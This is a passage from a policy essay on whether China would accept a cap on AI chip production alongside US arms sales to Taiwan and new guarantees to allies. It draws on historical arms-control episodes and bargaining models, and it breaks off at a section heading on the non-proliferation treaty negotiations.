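In 1991, after the Gulf War, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council began discussing restraints on arms exports to the Middle East, and that October they agreed on general guidelines. Two months before the 1992 US election, President George H. W. Bush announced the sale of F-16s to Taiwan. China said that he had broken the 1982 communiqué on arms sales, and it stopped attending the talks.

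The talks were already in trouble because Washington wanted special limits on surface-to-surface missiles, which China exported, but not on advanced fighters, an American speciality. Nine days after the Taiwan announcement, Bush said he would also sell 72 F-15s to Saudi Arabia. China was giving up talks that might have reduced its export sales and were unlikely to restrain the Americans.

China's conduct on missile exports is more worrying for a chip cap. Early in 1992 China promised in writing to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The United States lifted sanctions in return. Late that year, after the F-16 sale, American intelligence agencies received reports that China had shipped M-11 missiles to Pakistan. China denied breaking its promise, and Washington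 imposed new sanctions in August 1993. *Reluctant Restraint*, Evan Medeiros's 2007 history of China's non-proliferation policy, describes how Chinese officials came to argue that if selling missiles to Pakistan was proliferation, so was selling fighters to Taiwan.

China may therefore have stopped observing its missile promise without formally withdrawing it. A chip cap would fail if China did the same. But the missile promise was not a treaty, and no inspectors checked whether China kept it. The two governments also disagreed about whether the M-11 exceeded the limits, and China had probably agreed to the missile sale years earlier. In October 1994, China renewed the promise in exchange for relief from the sanctions, although the United States had not cancelled the F-16 sale.

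China reacted less severely to the 2010 US arms sale to Taiwan than its language suggested. It called off "all scheduled" military exchanges, whereas in October 2008, after a slightly larger sale, it had suspended every exchange. Paal (2010), in *China: Reaction to Taiwan Arms Sales*, suggested that Chinese officials had found a complete break hard to repair. A senior general had called for China to keep the exchanges it valued and cancel the ones the Americans valued. Beijing also cancelled vice-ministerial meetings on strategic security, arms control and non-proliferation, and threatened to punish the American companies involved in the sale.

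The Obama administration had delayed that sale, apparently hoping China would support tougher UN sanctions on Iran. According to Paal, the delay achieved nothing. When senior diplomats met in New York that January to discuss Iran, China sent only an official from its UN mission. The administration announced the sale less than two weeks later, but China still cooperated afterward. Hu attended Obama's nuclear security summit in Washington in April, and in June China voted for new sanctions on Iran after getting the text weakened.

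Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 involved no new weapons, but it provoked a wider response. On 5 August China's foreign ministry announced eight measures. It cancelled talks between senior commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. Climate talks resumed after Xi met Biden in Bali that November. Most of the military talks resumed only after the two met in California a year later, partly because of the Chinese surveillance balloon that the US Air Force shot down in February 2023. Washington made no known concession on Taiwan in return, beyond repeating that its policy had not changed. China stayed in the Paris climate agreement even while its climate talks with the US were suspended.

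The 2024 suspension looks most like what the objection predicts, because it concerned arms control and lasted a long time. American and Chinese officials had met on 6 November 2023 to discuss nuclear weapons. Over the next eight months, the State Department approved four sales to Taiwan, mostly of electronics, aircraft parts and drones, worth just over $1 billion together. Congress also set aside $2 billion in military financing. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024). A spokesman said China would keep communicating about arms control if the United States respected its "core interests" (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). The Biden administration wanted to keep nuclear talks separate from other disputes, and accused Beijing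 of making an arms race more likely.

China had reasons unrelated to Taiwan to avoid these talks. It has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A country expanding a smaller arsenal gains little from discussing limits, and the American proposals had not offered China anything it badly wanted. Liang also says the July statement confirmed that China had turned down an American offer of more talks, so China may have refused before it gave its explanation. China did continue some cooperation on nuclear risks. In September 2024 it warned the United States before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific.

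### Agreements that China made anyway

In January 1993, four months after the F-16 sale, China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans an entire class of weapons and requires members to let international inspectors into their chemical plants. A chip cap would need roughly the same kind of factory inspection. China ratified the convention in April 1997, the same month the first of those F-16s arrived in Taiwan.

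The nuclear test ban is better evidence, because the American moves were larger and China gave up more by signing the treaty. In June 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States. China suspended talks with Washington on missile exports and nuclear energy, and fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan over the following months. President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in March 1996, and in April he signed the joint security declaration with Japan. Throughout, Chinese diplomats in Geneva kept negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature.

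China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so the test ban preserved a large American lead in experience. China protected its interests by finishing a last series of tests before signing and by bargaining over the treaty's terms. It won a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection, and in return it dropped its demand for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. It did not make Clinton's withdrawal of the declaration with Japan a condition of signing.

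China faced other pressures to sign the test ban. Countries without nuclear weapons had agreed in 1995 to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, and they expected a test ban in return. Refusing would have angered many of the developing countries whose support Beijing values, while refusing a chip cap would not necessarily do so. China's adherence to the test ban is also in dispute. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, it has never entered into force, and Washington now alleges that China has resumed testing. The two countries met quietly about the allegation in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

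China has also accepted limits in exchange for technology. In October 1997, a month after Washington and Tokyo issued their new defence guidelines, Beijing promised not to begin new nuclear cooperation with Iran. In return, Clinton agreed to let American companies sell China civilian nuclear reactors. This deal may be the most useful precedent for trading a limit on chips for relief from export controls, although China gave up future business with Iran, whereas a chip cap would limit growth in one of its own strategic industries.

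A US arms sale to Taiwan also didn't stop China from signing a trade agreement. In August 2019 the Trump administration approved the sale of 66 new F-16s to Taiwan for $8 billion. China threatened sanctions on the companies involved, but five months later it signed the "phase one" trade agreement, promising to buy more American goods and stop forcing foreign firms to hand over technology. In return, it got some of the tariff relief it wanted. China then bought far less than it had promised, partly because of the pandemic, so the episode is better evidence that China would sign an agreement after an arms sale than that it would keep one.

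Other agreements required almost nothing of China. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended the nuclear talks four months earlier, and the United States had approved nearly $2 billion of air defences for Taiwan three weeks before the meeting. Beijing evidently did not see either dispute as a reason to withhold the statement. But neither country gave up weapons or admitted inspectors, so the statement is weak evidence of how China would respond to a limit on its own production.

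The 2026 summits followed a much larger arms sale. On 17 December 2025 the State Department announced that it had approved a package worth about $11 billion (Kuo, Hart and colleagues, 2026, *How to Ensure that $11 Billion in Potential Arms Sales*). It included rocket artillery and long-range ATACMS missiles. According to Responsible Statecraft, the sale surprised Chinese officials because Trump and Xi had recently held a friendly meeting in South Korea. China responded with large military exercises around Taiwan.

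Xi nonetheless received Trump in Beijing in May, visited the White House in September and met him again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments also set up their AI dialogue that year. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no date and mentioned no limits on weapons, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

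These meetings are weak evidence that China can tolerate arms sales, because Trump withheld the next package and Xi may have kept meeting him partly for that reason.

### The $14 billion package

Before a large arms sale, an American administration usually shows its plans informally to senior members of the congressional foreign affairs committees. It then formally notifies Congress, which has 30 days to try to block a sale to Taiwan. In January 2026 the committees informally cleared a package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion. Trump had still not given final approval on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

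The package would strengthen Taiwan's air defences. It includes Patriot missiles, a radar that covers every direction and an automated command system, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). Taiwan's parliament has already funded both this package and the one from December through a $25 billion special defence budget passed in May, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Shouldn't Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales*.

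When Trump met Xi in Beijing that month, Xi warned him that mistakes over Taiwan could lead to conflict. Trump said afterwards that he had not decided whether to approve the sale. The United States paused it after the meeting, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). Trump has called the arms a "very good negotiating chip" and said he discussed them with Xi "in great detail". Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk argue in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* that this goes against the spirit of Reagan's assurance to Taipei about not consulting Beijing.

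Trump's officials have given a different explanation. In May the acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, told senators that the United States had paused sales to make sure it had enough munitions for its war with Iran, although he added that it had plenty. *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales* (Blanchard and Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's government had received no notice of a delay. In June Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the package was under review and that "paused" was the wrong word (Taipei Times, *Taiwan arms sale under review, not ‘paused’*, 2026). In September he said that Washington had to balance arms sales against its own needs (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. arms sales to Taiwan a complex issue, still under review*, 2026).

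This explanation has some merit. Taiwan is waiting for almost $30 billion of weapons it has already ordered, and the war has used up some of the same missiles. *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026) quotes a Taiwanese defence specialist who thinks manufacturing limits, not politics, are holding up deliveries. But a shortage explains late deliveries better than it explains why Trump has not approved the new package. American factories would need years to make the new weapons, so he could approve the package now without taking missiles from American forces in the war. His remarks about negotiating make it likely that he is also withholding approval for diplomatic reasons.

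Trump had diplomatic reasons to keep waiting. In August, the Republican congressman Michael McCaul expected the formal notification soon, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). But after the September summit, analysts thought Trump might hold off because he and Xi planned to meet twice more before the end of the year, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026). The US-China trade truce also needed attention, since the two leaders had extended it at the summit only to 10 January 2027.

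The hold does not affect weapons that Trump or earlier presidents have already approved. *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update* (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, 2026) reports that Taiwan received the first two F-16s from the 2019 sale in October 2026 and three more in early November. The $11 billion package is also going ahead. Congress received no new notifications of government-run arms sales to Taiwan in October. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen a few weeks after the first jets arrived, so China seems to care more about new American decisions than about deliveries under old ones.

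### What Xi has asked for

Xi has used the summits to ask for more than a delay. In September he said he hoped the United States would "adhere to the correct position of opposing 'Taiwan independence'" and treat Taiwan cautiously. Washington usually says it does not support independence, which is weaker than opposing it. David Sacks, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit*, points out that the Chinese verb translated as "adhere to" means "persist". Xi was speaking as if Trump had already adopted the stronger position.

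Xi also described careful handling of Taiwan as the basis for strategic cooperation between the two countries. Taken literally, this would make almost any agreement depend on Taiwan, including one on chips. Yet neither government mentioned Taiwan in its summary at the end of the summit, and they still agreed to start the AI dialogue. Xi may have asked for as much as he could and then accepted less.

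Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen. In the English version of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. ABC News translates the same sentence as "keep doing the right thing", which again implies that Xi was satisfied with Trump's conduct so far. Trump answered that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. He has not publicly promised to reduce arms sales, and deLisle (2026) had noted in *Fearful Summitry* that there was no such promise after the May summit.

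China has not clearly given anything in exchange for the hold. In Shenzhen, Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep nuclear cuts before it joins arms control talks. The Arms Control Association noticed the omission, but one omission does not establish a new policy. Trump also told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would cut his own arsenal by 2,000 warheads. His accounts of his own negotiations are unreliable. If this one is accurate, China wanted cuts to the American arsenal in return for a nuclear limit, rather than concessions on arms for Taiwan.

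The hold could make a later deal on chips more difficult. Glaser and Munk argue that China takes the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of American arms sales, and that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. If Washington released the $14 billion package to win Taiwan's consent to a chip cap, Chinese officials could see the sale as the loss of a concession and as a reward to Taiwan for joining an agreement that China was also supposed to sign. A year earlier, they might have treated the same sale as unwelcome but familiar.

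Past disruptions suggest that the hold on US arms sales to Taiwan will end. Glaser and Munk count three earlier ones since 2005, and new sales followed each. The longest lasted from 2011 to 2015, when the Obama administration approved a $1.8 billion package. China protested and threatened to punish the companies involved, but in September 2016 Xi and Obama jointly announced that their countries were joining the Paris climate agreement.

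Trump may release the current package in parts. A US official said in October that the chances of dividing it had risen sharply, according to eNCA, and Glaser and Munk recommend starting with a small portion. If he releases part of it while the AI and nuclear dialogues are under way, China's response will be better evidence than most of the older cases. China's refusal to attend the next meeting would support the objection, while continued talks would weaken it only slightly unless the two sides were by then discussing limits that mattered to them.

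### Suspending talks and refusing a treaty

After the US announced the sale of F-16s to Taiwan in September 1992, China left the Middle East arms control talks but still accepted the GATT compromise on Taiwan's application. It stood to lose more by walking out of the GATT negotiations than by leaving the arms control talks.

China gives up little by suspending talks, since it can usually resume them when it likes. Suspending them also lets the government show the Chinese public that it has responded, without a trade war or a military clash. Beijing might therefore suspend talks over an arms sale but still be willing to sign a more useful treaty despite the same sale.

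When China suspends minor talks after a large US arms sale to Taiwan, that is only weak evidence that it would refuse a valuable treaty over Taiwan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance China would refuse, and that China suspends minor talks after 95% of large arms sales if it would refuse the treaty and after 75% if it would sign. Seeing one suspension should then raise the observer's estimate of a refusal from 50% to about 56%. The observer would learn much more from a case in which China gave up something it wanted over Taiwan.

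China had little to gain from the five-power talks it left in 1992 or the nuclear consultations it suspended in 2024. It gained more from climate cooperation, which it suspended in 2022 but resumed within months. In 1997 and 2020 it signed agreements that offered nuclear technology and tariff relief, despite recent American support for Taiwan or Japan. But these are only a few cases, chosen in hindsight. China was also weaker in the 1990s and had more reason to avoid a break with Washington, so it might hold out for more today.

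As far as is publicly known, China has never left a binding arms control treaty over Taiwan. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992 and stayed in after the F-16 sale to Taiwan that September. It also stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention through every later sale. Leaving a treaty is harder to reverse than missing a meeting, and it would release other countries from commitments that benefit China.

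Beijing has gone further when Taiwan's status was in question. In 1958 it withdrew from the International Olympic Committee over the committee's recognition of Taiwan, and it did not return until 1979. In 1999 it vetoed the extension of a UN peacekeeping mission in Macedonia a few weeks after that country recognised Taiwan, although Chinese diplomats gave another reason. These cases, which did not involve American weapons, suggest that the wording of Taiwan's participation in a cap could cause a more lasting break than an arms sale.

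China could also damage a chip cap without leaving it. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, because of American support for Ukraine. It stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the warhead limits. China could likewise keep inspectors out of its chip factories after an American arms sale to Taiwan while insisting it was still obeying the cap. If the agreement's council needed consensus for its main decisions, as in the MIRI draft, China could block them by staying away.

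All of the episodes concern arms sales, visits, or alliances with other countries. The United States has not signed a new commitment to defend Taiwan since its defence treaty with the island ended in 1980, so nobody has seen how China would respond to one during arms control talks. China has signed arms control treaties after US arms sales to Taiwan, which is reasonable evidence that it might accept a cap alongside more weapons for the island, but much weaker evidence that it would accept one alongside a new defence treaty.

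## Refusal or a higher price: China's choice as a bargaining problem

The objection's last premise is that new guarantees would harm China more than a chip cap would help it. Even if that were true of one offer, Washington could improve it by choosing a less threatening guarantee, paying the allies partly in money, or compensating China too. None of this would help if Beijing objected to the guarantees so strongly that nothing could make up for them.

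### Why a high price looks like a refusal

A reservation price is the worst deal a party would accept rather than have no agreement. Someone selling a house may have a reservation price of $500,000, while a neighbour would not sell the family home for any sum. Both would refuse an offer of $400,000, so a buyer could not tell from the refusals alone which of them would accept a higher one.

China's threats over arms sales are hard to read for the same reason. According to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), Beijing apparently warned Washington that it would cancel the September summit if Trump approved the $14 billion package for Taiwan. He did not approve it and the summit took place, so nobody found out whether Beijing meant it. Xi's demands were also a poor guide to what he would accept. Sources in AsiaOne's *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (2026) expected him to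 seek an end to the sales, but he agreed to the AI dialogue without one.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains that states have good reasons to overstate their objections. He asks why countries fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Suppose two parties can either agree to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if both are certain of winning, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no split can give both that much.

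The two governments could make the same mistake about the alternative to a chip cap, which is a race to build AI. If Chinese leaders expect their chip industry to grow quickly and American leaders expect it to stay small, each side will think it can do well without a deal. China knows more than the United States about Chinese memory chip production, and could in principle share the figures. But American officials would have reason to doubt them, because China would have an incentive to exaggerate.

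A deal can fail because Washington does not know the lowest payment China would accept. As an invented example, suppose a cap is worth 5 to Washington, which thinks there is a 60% chance that China would sign for a payment of 1 and a 40% chance that it would hold out for 3. An offer of 3 is certain to succeed and leaves Washington with 2. An offer of 1 leaves it with 4 if China accepts and nothing if China refuses, or 2.4 on average. Washington therefore does better on average with the low offer, even though there is a 40% chance that China will refuse it when both would have preferred a deal at 3 to no deal.

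If American officials asked Beijing how much it wanted, and a tough answer would raise the offer from 1 to 3, Chinese officials would give that answer whether or not it was true. Fearon proves a version of this for his own model, in which statements that one side can make without penalty do not change what the other side demands.

Actions that hurt the country taking them are more convincing than statements. China's own losses in the dispute over South Korea's THAAD missile defences suggest that its objection was sincere, but its later settlement with Seoul shows that it was also willing to accept terms. It has not yet softened its demands in the dispute with Japan.

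China might also refuse an offer it would otherwise accept, to protect its reputation. Fearon notes that a state may choose a damaging fight if compromising would lead other states to think it gives in easily. If Beijing tolerated new guarantees in return for a chip cap, Washington might attach guarantees to the next agreement too. American negotiators would therefore learn little from a first refusal, and more from changing the terms and seeing whether China's answer changed.

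### A model with three parties

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers and cannot predict what China would do. G and L have different meanings here than in the formula for net change in commitment.

China joins if G − L + s ≥ h × g. Here G is what China gains from the cap, L is what it loses by making fewer chips, s is any payment to China, g is the size of the guarantee, and h is the harm each unit of guarantee does to China.

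The allies join if g + v ≥ c, where v is any non-military payment they receive and c is what the cap costs them. The smallest guarantee they will accept is therefore c − v. A larger one would only harm China more, so a deal exists if China can accept the smallest:

h × (c − v) ≤ G − L + s

Suppose that G is 10, L is 4, h is 0.8 and c is 8, with no payment to anyone. The allies need a guarantee of 8, which harms China by 6.4. China's net gain from the cap is only 6, so there is no deal. The table changes one term at a time.

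| Change | Guarantee the allies need | Harm to China | China's gain before the harm | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6.4 | 6 | No |
| Less harmful guarantee (h = 0.6) | 8 | 4.8 | 6 | Yes |
| Payment to the allies (v = 2) | 6 | 4.8 | 6 | Yes |
| Payment to China (s = 1) | 8 | 6.4 | 7 | Yes |

A lower h could mean giving Japan short-range anti-ship missiles instead of long-range ones. Tariff relief or money for the allies would count as v. For China, s could be looser export controls, as in Belfield's plan. Washington could also reduce L by giving China a larger share of the permitted output.

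A deal becomes possible with much smaller changes, once h falls to 0.75, v rises to 0.5 or s rises to 0.4. If a unit of payment costs Washington the same whoever receives it, paying China works slightly better here than paying the allies. One unit for China closes the gap by 1, while one unit for the allies closes it by 0.8, because it lets them accept a smaller guarantee. Paying the allies would work better if the guarantee did more than one unit of harm per unit of protection, as a treaty with Taiwan probably would.

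An absolute refusal would mean that no offer, however generous, could satisfy China's condition for joining. China's refusal might be absolute only for some kinds of guarantee. For example, Beijing could reject any cap that came with a defence treaty for Taiwan but still bargain over one that came with more American troops in South Korea.

### When the guarantee takes effect

So far the model has assumed that China can prevent the guarantee by refusing the cap. Washington need not give it that power. Let g₁ be the guarantee the allies get if China joins and g₂ the one they get if it refuses. Joining is worth G − L + s − h × g₁ to China, and refusing is worth −h × g₂, if the cap collapses without it. China therefore joins if:

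G − L + s ≥ h × (g₁ − g₂)

Only the difference between the two guarantees affects the choice. The next table uses the original numbers, which allowed no deal.

| What the allies get | China's result if it joins | China's result if it refuses | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 only if China joins | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 8 whatever China does | −0.4 | −6.4 | 6 |
| 8 if China joins, 11 if it refuses | −0.4 | −8.8 | 8.4 |

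In the first case, China can block the guarantee by staying out of the cap, so the harm counts fully against joining. The objection assumes this case.

In the second, Washington protects the allies once they accept the cap, even if China turns it down. China suffers the 6.4 of harm either way, so it can only decide whether to take the 6 that the cap offers. It joins, though it ends up slightly worse off than if nobody had proposed the deal. The objection's conclusion is therefore false, even though its last premise can be true because the harm exceeds the gain.

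Washington risks giving its allies security guarantees even if China stays out. It would then have a larger commitment to defend them and no chip cap. It would also have nothing left to withhold from the allies, who could keep their protection and go back to unlimited chip production. They would be better off than under the deal, so they might not try very hard to bring China in. Washington could reduce that risk by making the guarantees depend on the allies' own compliance.

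If the allies kept their limits anyway, China could benefit from their restraint without limiting itself. If this free ride were worth 5 to China, joining would still be slightly better, because it is worth 6. A free ride worth 7 would keep China out, even though the guarantee no longer affected its choice.

In the third case, refusing would make China worse off. It would join even if the cap left it with a net loss, as long as that loss was below 2.4. NATO made an offer of this kind to the Soviet Union in 1979, when it said it would deploy new missiles in Europe unless talks made them unnecessary. Trump has hinted at something similar with the $14 billion package. In the Associated Press's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026), he says he is holding it "in abeyance" and that his decision "depends on China". The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar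 Taiwan arms deal* (2026) cites observers who thought he might be miscalculating if he tried to use it to pressure Beijing further.

The threat also gives the allies a reason to hope the talks fail. In the example, they get a guarantee of 8 for a sacrifice of 8 if the deal succeeds, but a guarantee of 11 for no sacrifice if China refuses.

### Bargains that affect outsiders

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies sales that harm people who take no part in them. Its first example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Russia and the United States did not need the missiles but feared that other countries would get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received large payments from both. In 1994 the United States provided $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million for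 dismantling the weapons. Russia apparently cancelled about $900 million of debt.

In the model, a seller has one item, and each potential buyer loses something if a rival gets it. Suppose two countries each value a weapon at 3 and would each lose 5 if the other had it. The seller can sell the weapon to one of them for 8, because that country gains 3 and avoids a loss of 5. But the seller can earn 10 by keeping the weapon and collecting 5 from each country, since each knows the seller would otherwise give the weapon to its rival.

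Buyers in this model cannot avoid the harm by staying out of the sale, or "escape to the moon" as Jehiel and colleagues put it. A buyer's payoff from refusing depends on what the seller would do next. For a chip cap, Washington is the seller, an ally is the buyer, and China is the country that loses if the sale goes through. China's payoff from refusing is zero only if Washington would then withhold the guarantee from the ally. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022) applies the same logic to data, where the seller "punishes" a firm that refuses to buy by giving its competitors the best possible advice.

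The Ukrainian case also suggests another bargain, in which Washington would threaten a guarantee and then drop it in return for China's signature. With the original numbers, China would give up as much as 6.4 to avoid a guarantee of 8. China was on the other side of such a trade in 1994, when it made a promise on missile exports. But the producing allies would still have to limit their chips, and Washington would have to compensate them fully in other ways, with v equal to 8. Taiwan would also have reason to feel betrayed. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told the Associated Press that one of the island's "nightmare scenarios" was to be on the menu instead of at the negotiating table.

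The theory depends heavily on the seller's ability to commit to its threats. Jehiel and colleagues assume that it will carry them out, but acknowledge that it may not want to when the time comes. If China refused a cap, a president who had threatened to respond with a larger guarantee would have to accept a greater risk of war to keep his word, so Chinese leaders might expect him to back down. The threat would be more believable if Washington already wanted to give the larger guarantee for other reasons, but then China might suspect that Washington would give it whatever China did.

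China could also refuse to discuss a cap at all, so that the US never learned what terms China would accept. In *Strategic nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) study parties who do better by staying out of a bargain that affects them. One of their examples is the international negotiations over where to locate the European Central Bank.

### Whether the bargain would last

A deal that both sides prefer can still fail if one expects the other to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can arise even when neither side has secrets, because no higher authority can make governments keep their promises.

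In the version of the model with the less harmful guarantee, China gains 6 from the cap and loses 4.8 from the guarantee. Suppose the cap may collapse at once because a new American president withdraws, while the guarantee stays. If China thinks the cap has a 90% chance of lasting, its expected gain from the cap is 5.4, and it still joins. At 75%, the expected gain is 4.5, less than the loss, and it refuses. China joins only if it thinks the cap has at least an 80% chance of lasting, even though it would accept the terms if it could rely on them.

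*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats an AI agreement as a game between two powers that have already signed and may cheat. If either catches the other cheating, both return to an unrestricted race. This two-party model leaves out the allies that produce chips. If the US had given them new security guarantees in exchange for the cap, those guarantees would remain after the race resumed, and China would be worse off than before it signed.

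American officials would fear the opposite, that a member might build up its chip industry and then withdraw. Scher and colleagues share this concern. Ceilings that let Chinese output grow would make China more likely to sign but would also increase that risk.

The problem is worse when the thing being divided is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Fearon thinks this may have helped cause a war that both countries wanted to avoid. Similarly, if a cap on computing power kept China far behind in AI, Washington might use its lead to press for concessions on other issues, and it could not easily promise never to do so. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and rates commitment problems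 as a more important cause of war than secret information.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is that China may refuse to trade away some claims for anything. In the model, harm grows steadily with the size of the guarantee, so China can always tolerate a small enough one. But a treaty with Taiwan might do most of its harm on signing, because it would treat the island as a state. If signing alone took 5 from China's net gain of 6, only 1 would remain to offset the military harm, and even a very weak treaty would probably be too much.

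Fearon doubts that many disputes are impossible to divide by nature, since states can usually add money or concessions on other subjects. Princes once bought and sold land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. He thinks nationalism later made such trades much harder in domestic politics. Taiwan fits this account well. Beijing accepted careful wording when China and Taiwan both joined the World Trade Organization, but a Chinese leader could not openly sell the country's claim to the island for a larger chip allowance.

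The model also treats each country as one decision-maker, but the people who gain from a cap would often be different from those who lose. Chinese officials worried about losing control of AI might want to sign, while chip companies and the armed forces objected. The model doesn't consider whether Washington would agree to its side of the deal either. Senators might reject a payment to China that made sense in theory, or a guarantee they thought too dangerous.

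China could also sign the cap but punish Japan or South Korea for accepting American protection, which would lead those countries to ask for a larger guarantee. Suppose that Chinese retaliation did 0.2 units of harm to the allies for every unit of guarantee. They would then need a guarantee of 10 instead of 8, because retaliation would cancel 2 units of its benefit, and the harm to China would rise from 6.4 to 8. Chinese leaders might also retaliate out of anger, or refuse a deal that served their interests because they felt Washington had forced it on them. Both reactions are most likely when the guarantee grows if China refuses, since that offer is openly a threat.

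Nobody can measure these gains and harms. Even Chinese leaders may not know how many chips they would give up to keep a missile battery out of Japan, and their answer could change after an AI accident or a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. In the example, lowering h from 0.8 to 0.75 turns a refusal into a deal, and outside estimates of what Beijing wants are far too imprecise to distinguish those two values.

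## Two arms treaties the Soviet Union signed with US alliances intact

Twice during the Cold War, the Soviet Union faced a choice like the one China would face over a chip cap. The United States wanted it to sign an arms treaty while also strengthening US protection of European allies. Moscow signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, and NATO remained intact through both negotiations. During the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks, Washington replaced a guarantee that Moscow refused to accept with one that Moscow could tolerate. In the INF case, Washington went ahead with a guarantee that Moscow hated and later traded it away.

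### The missile fleet Moscow refused

By 1960 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in Western Europe. It kept custody of them, and allied forces could use them only if the American president released them in a war. West Germany, the ally most exposed to attack, had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons and had little say over the American ones. France tested its own bomb in February 1960, and officials in Washington and Moscow feared that West Germany would want one too.

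The United States answered with the Multilateral Force (MLF), which it first described to its allies in December 1960. In its later form, the MLF would have been a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with crews from several NATO countries and an American general in overall command. The fleet was meant to give West Germany a larger voice, remove its reasons for building a bomb and keep it under American leadership, according to Alberque (2017), who draws partly on Hal Brands's *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* (2007). Alberque's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* traces the negotiations through American, NATO and Soviet-bloc archives.

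According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1963), President Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 10 October 1963 that the fleet would make it harder for the Germans to press for their own weapons. Without it, he said, other countries might seek weapons they could fire without American consent. Gromyko replied that a treaty binding West Germany would solve that problem, and that the fleet was the obstacle to a treaty.

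Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was more relaxed in private. Eight days before that meeting, his government had told its Warsaw Pact allies that it would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing if a non-proliferation agreement constrained West Germany. According to a November 1964 speech by the Polish leader Władysław Gomułka, reprinted in NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018), Khrushchev believed that the fleet would not change the balance of forces and might even help, because the United States would restrain the Germans. Some Chinese analysts later saw the US-Japan alliance in much the same way.

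Gomułka and the East Germans objected strongly, and official Soviet policy stayed hostile. After Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, his successors took a harder line. That December, Gromyko told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Moscow would regard the fleet, "in whatever form", as a hostile act. American officials could not tell whether such objections were sincere or meant to divide NATO, and they would have the same difficulty judging objections from Beijing.

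The fleet had other problems. France saw it as a tool of American leadership, Britain proposed a different force, and the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, alarmed the other allies by suggesting that West Germany and the United States might share weapons without them. President Johnson stopped promoting the fleet in December 1964 and leaked his instructions so that Soviet leaders would know. But some of his officials continued to support the idea, and Soviet leaders worried about it for almost two more years.

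In mid-1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara instead proposed a committee where the allies would discuss nuclear planning. American officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of ships and missiles. West Germany would learn more about how NATO might use nuclear weapons and have a say in the plans, but would not own any part of a warhead.

### Agreeing on the words

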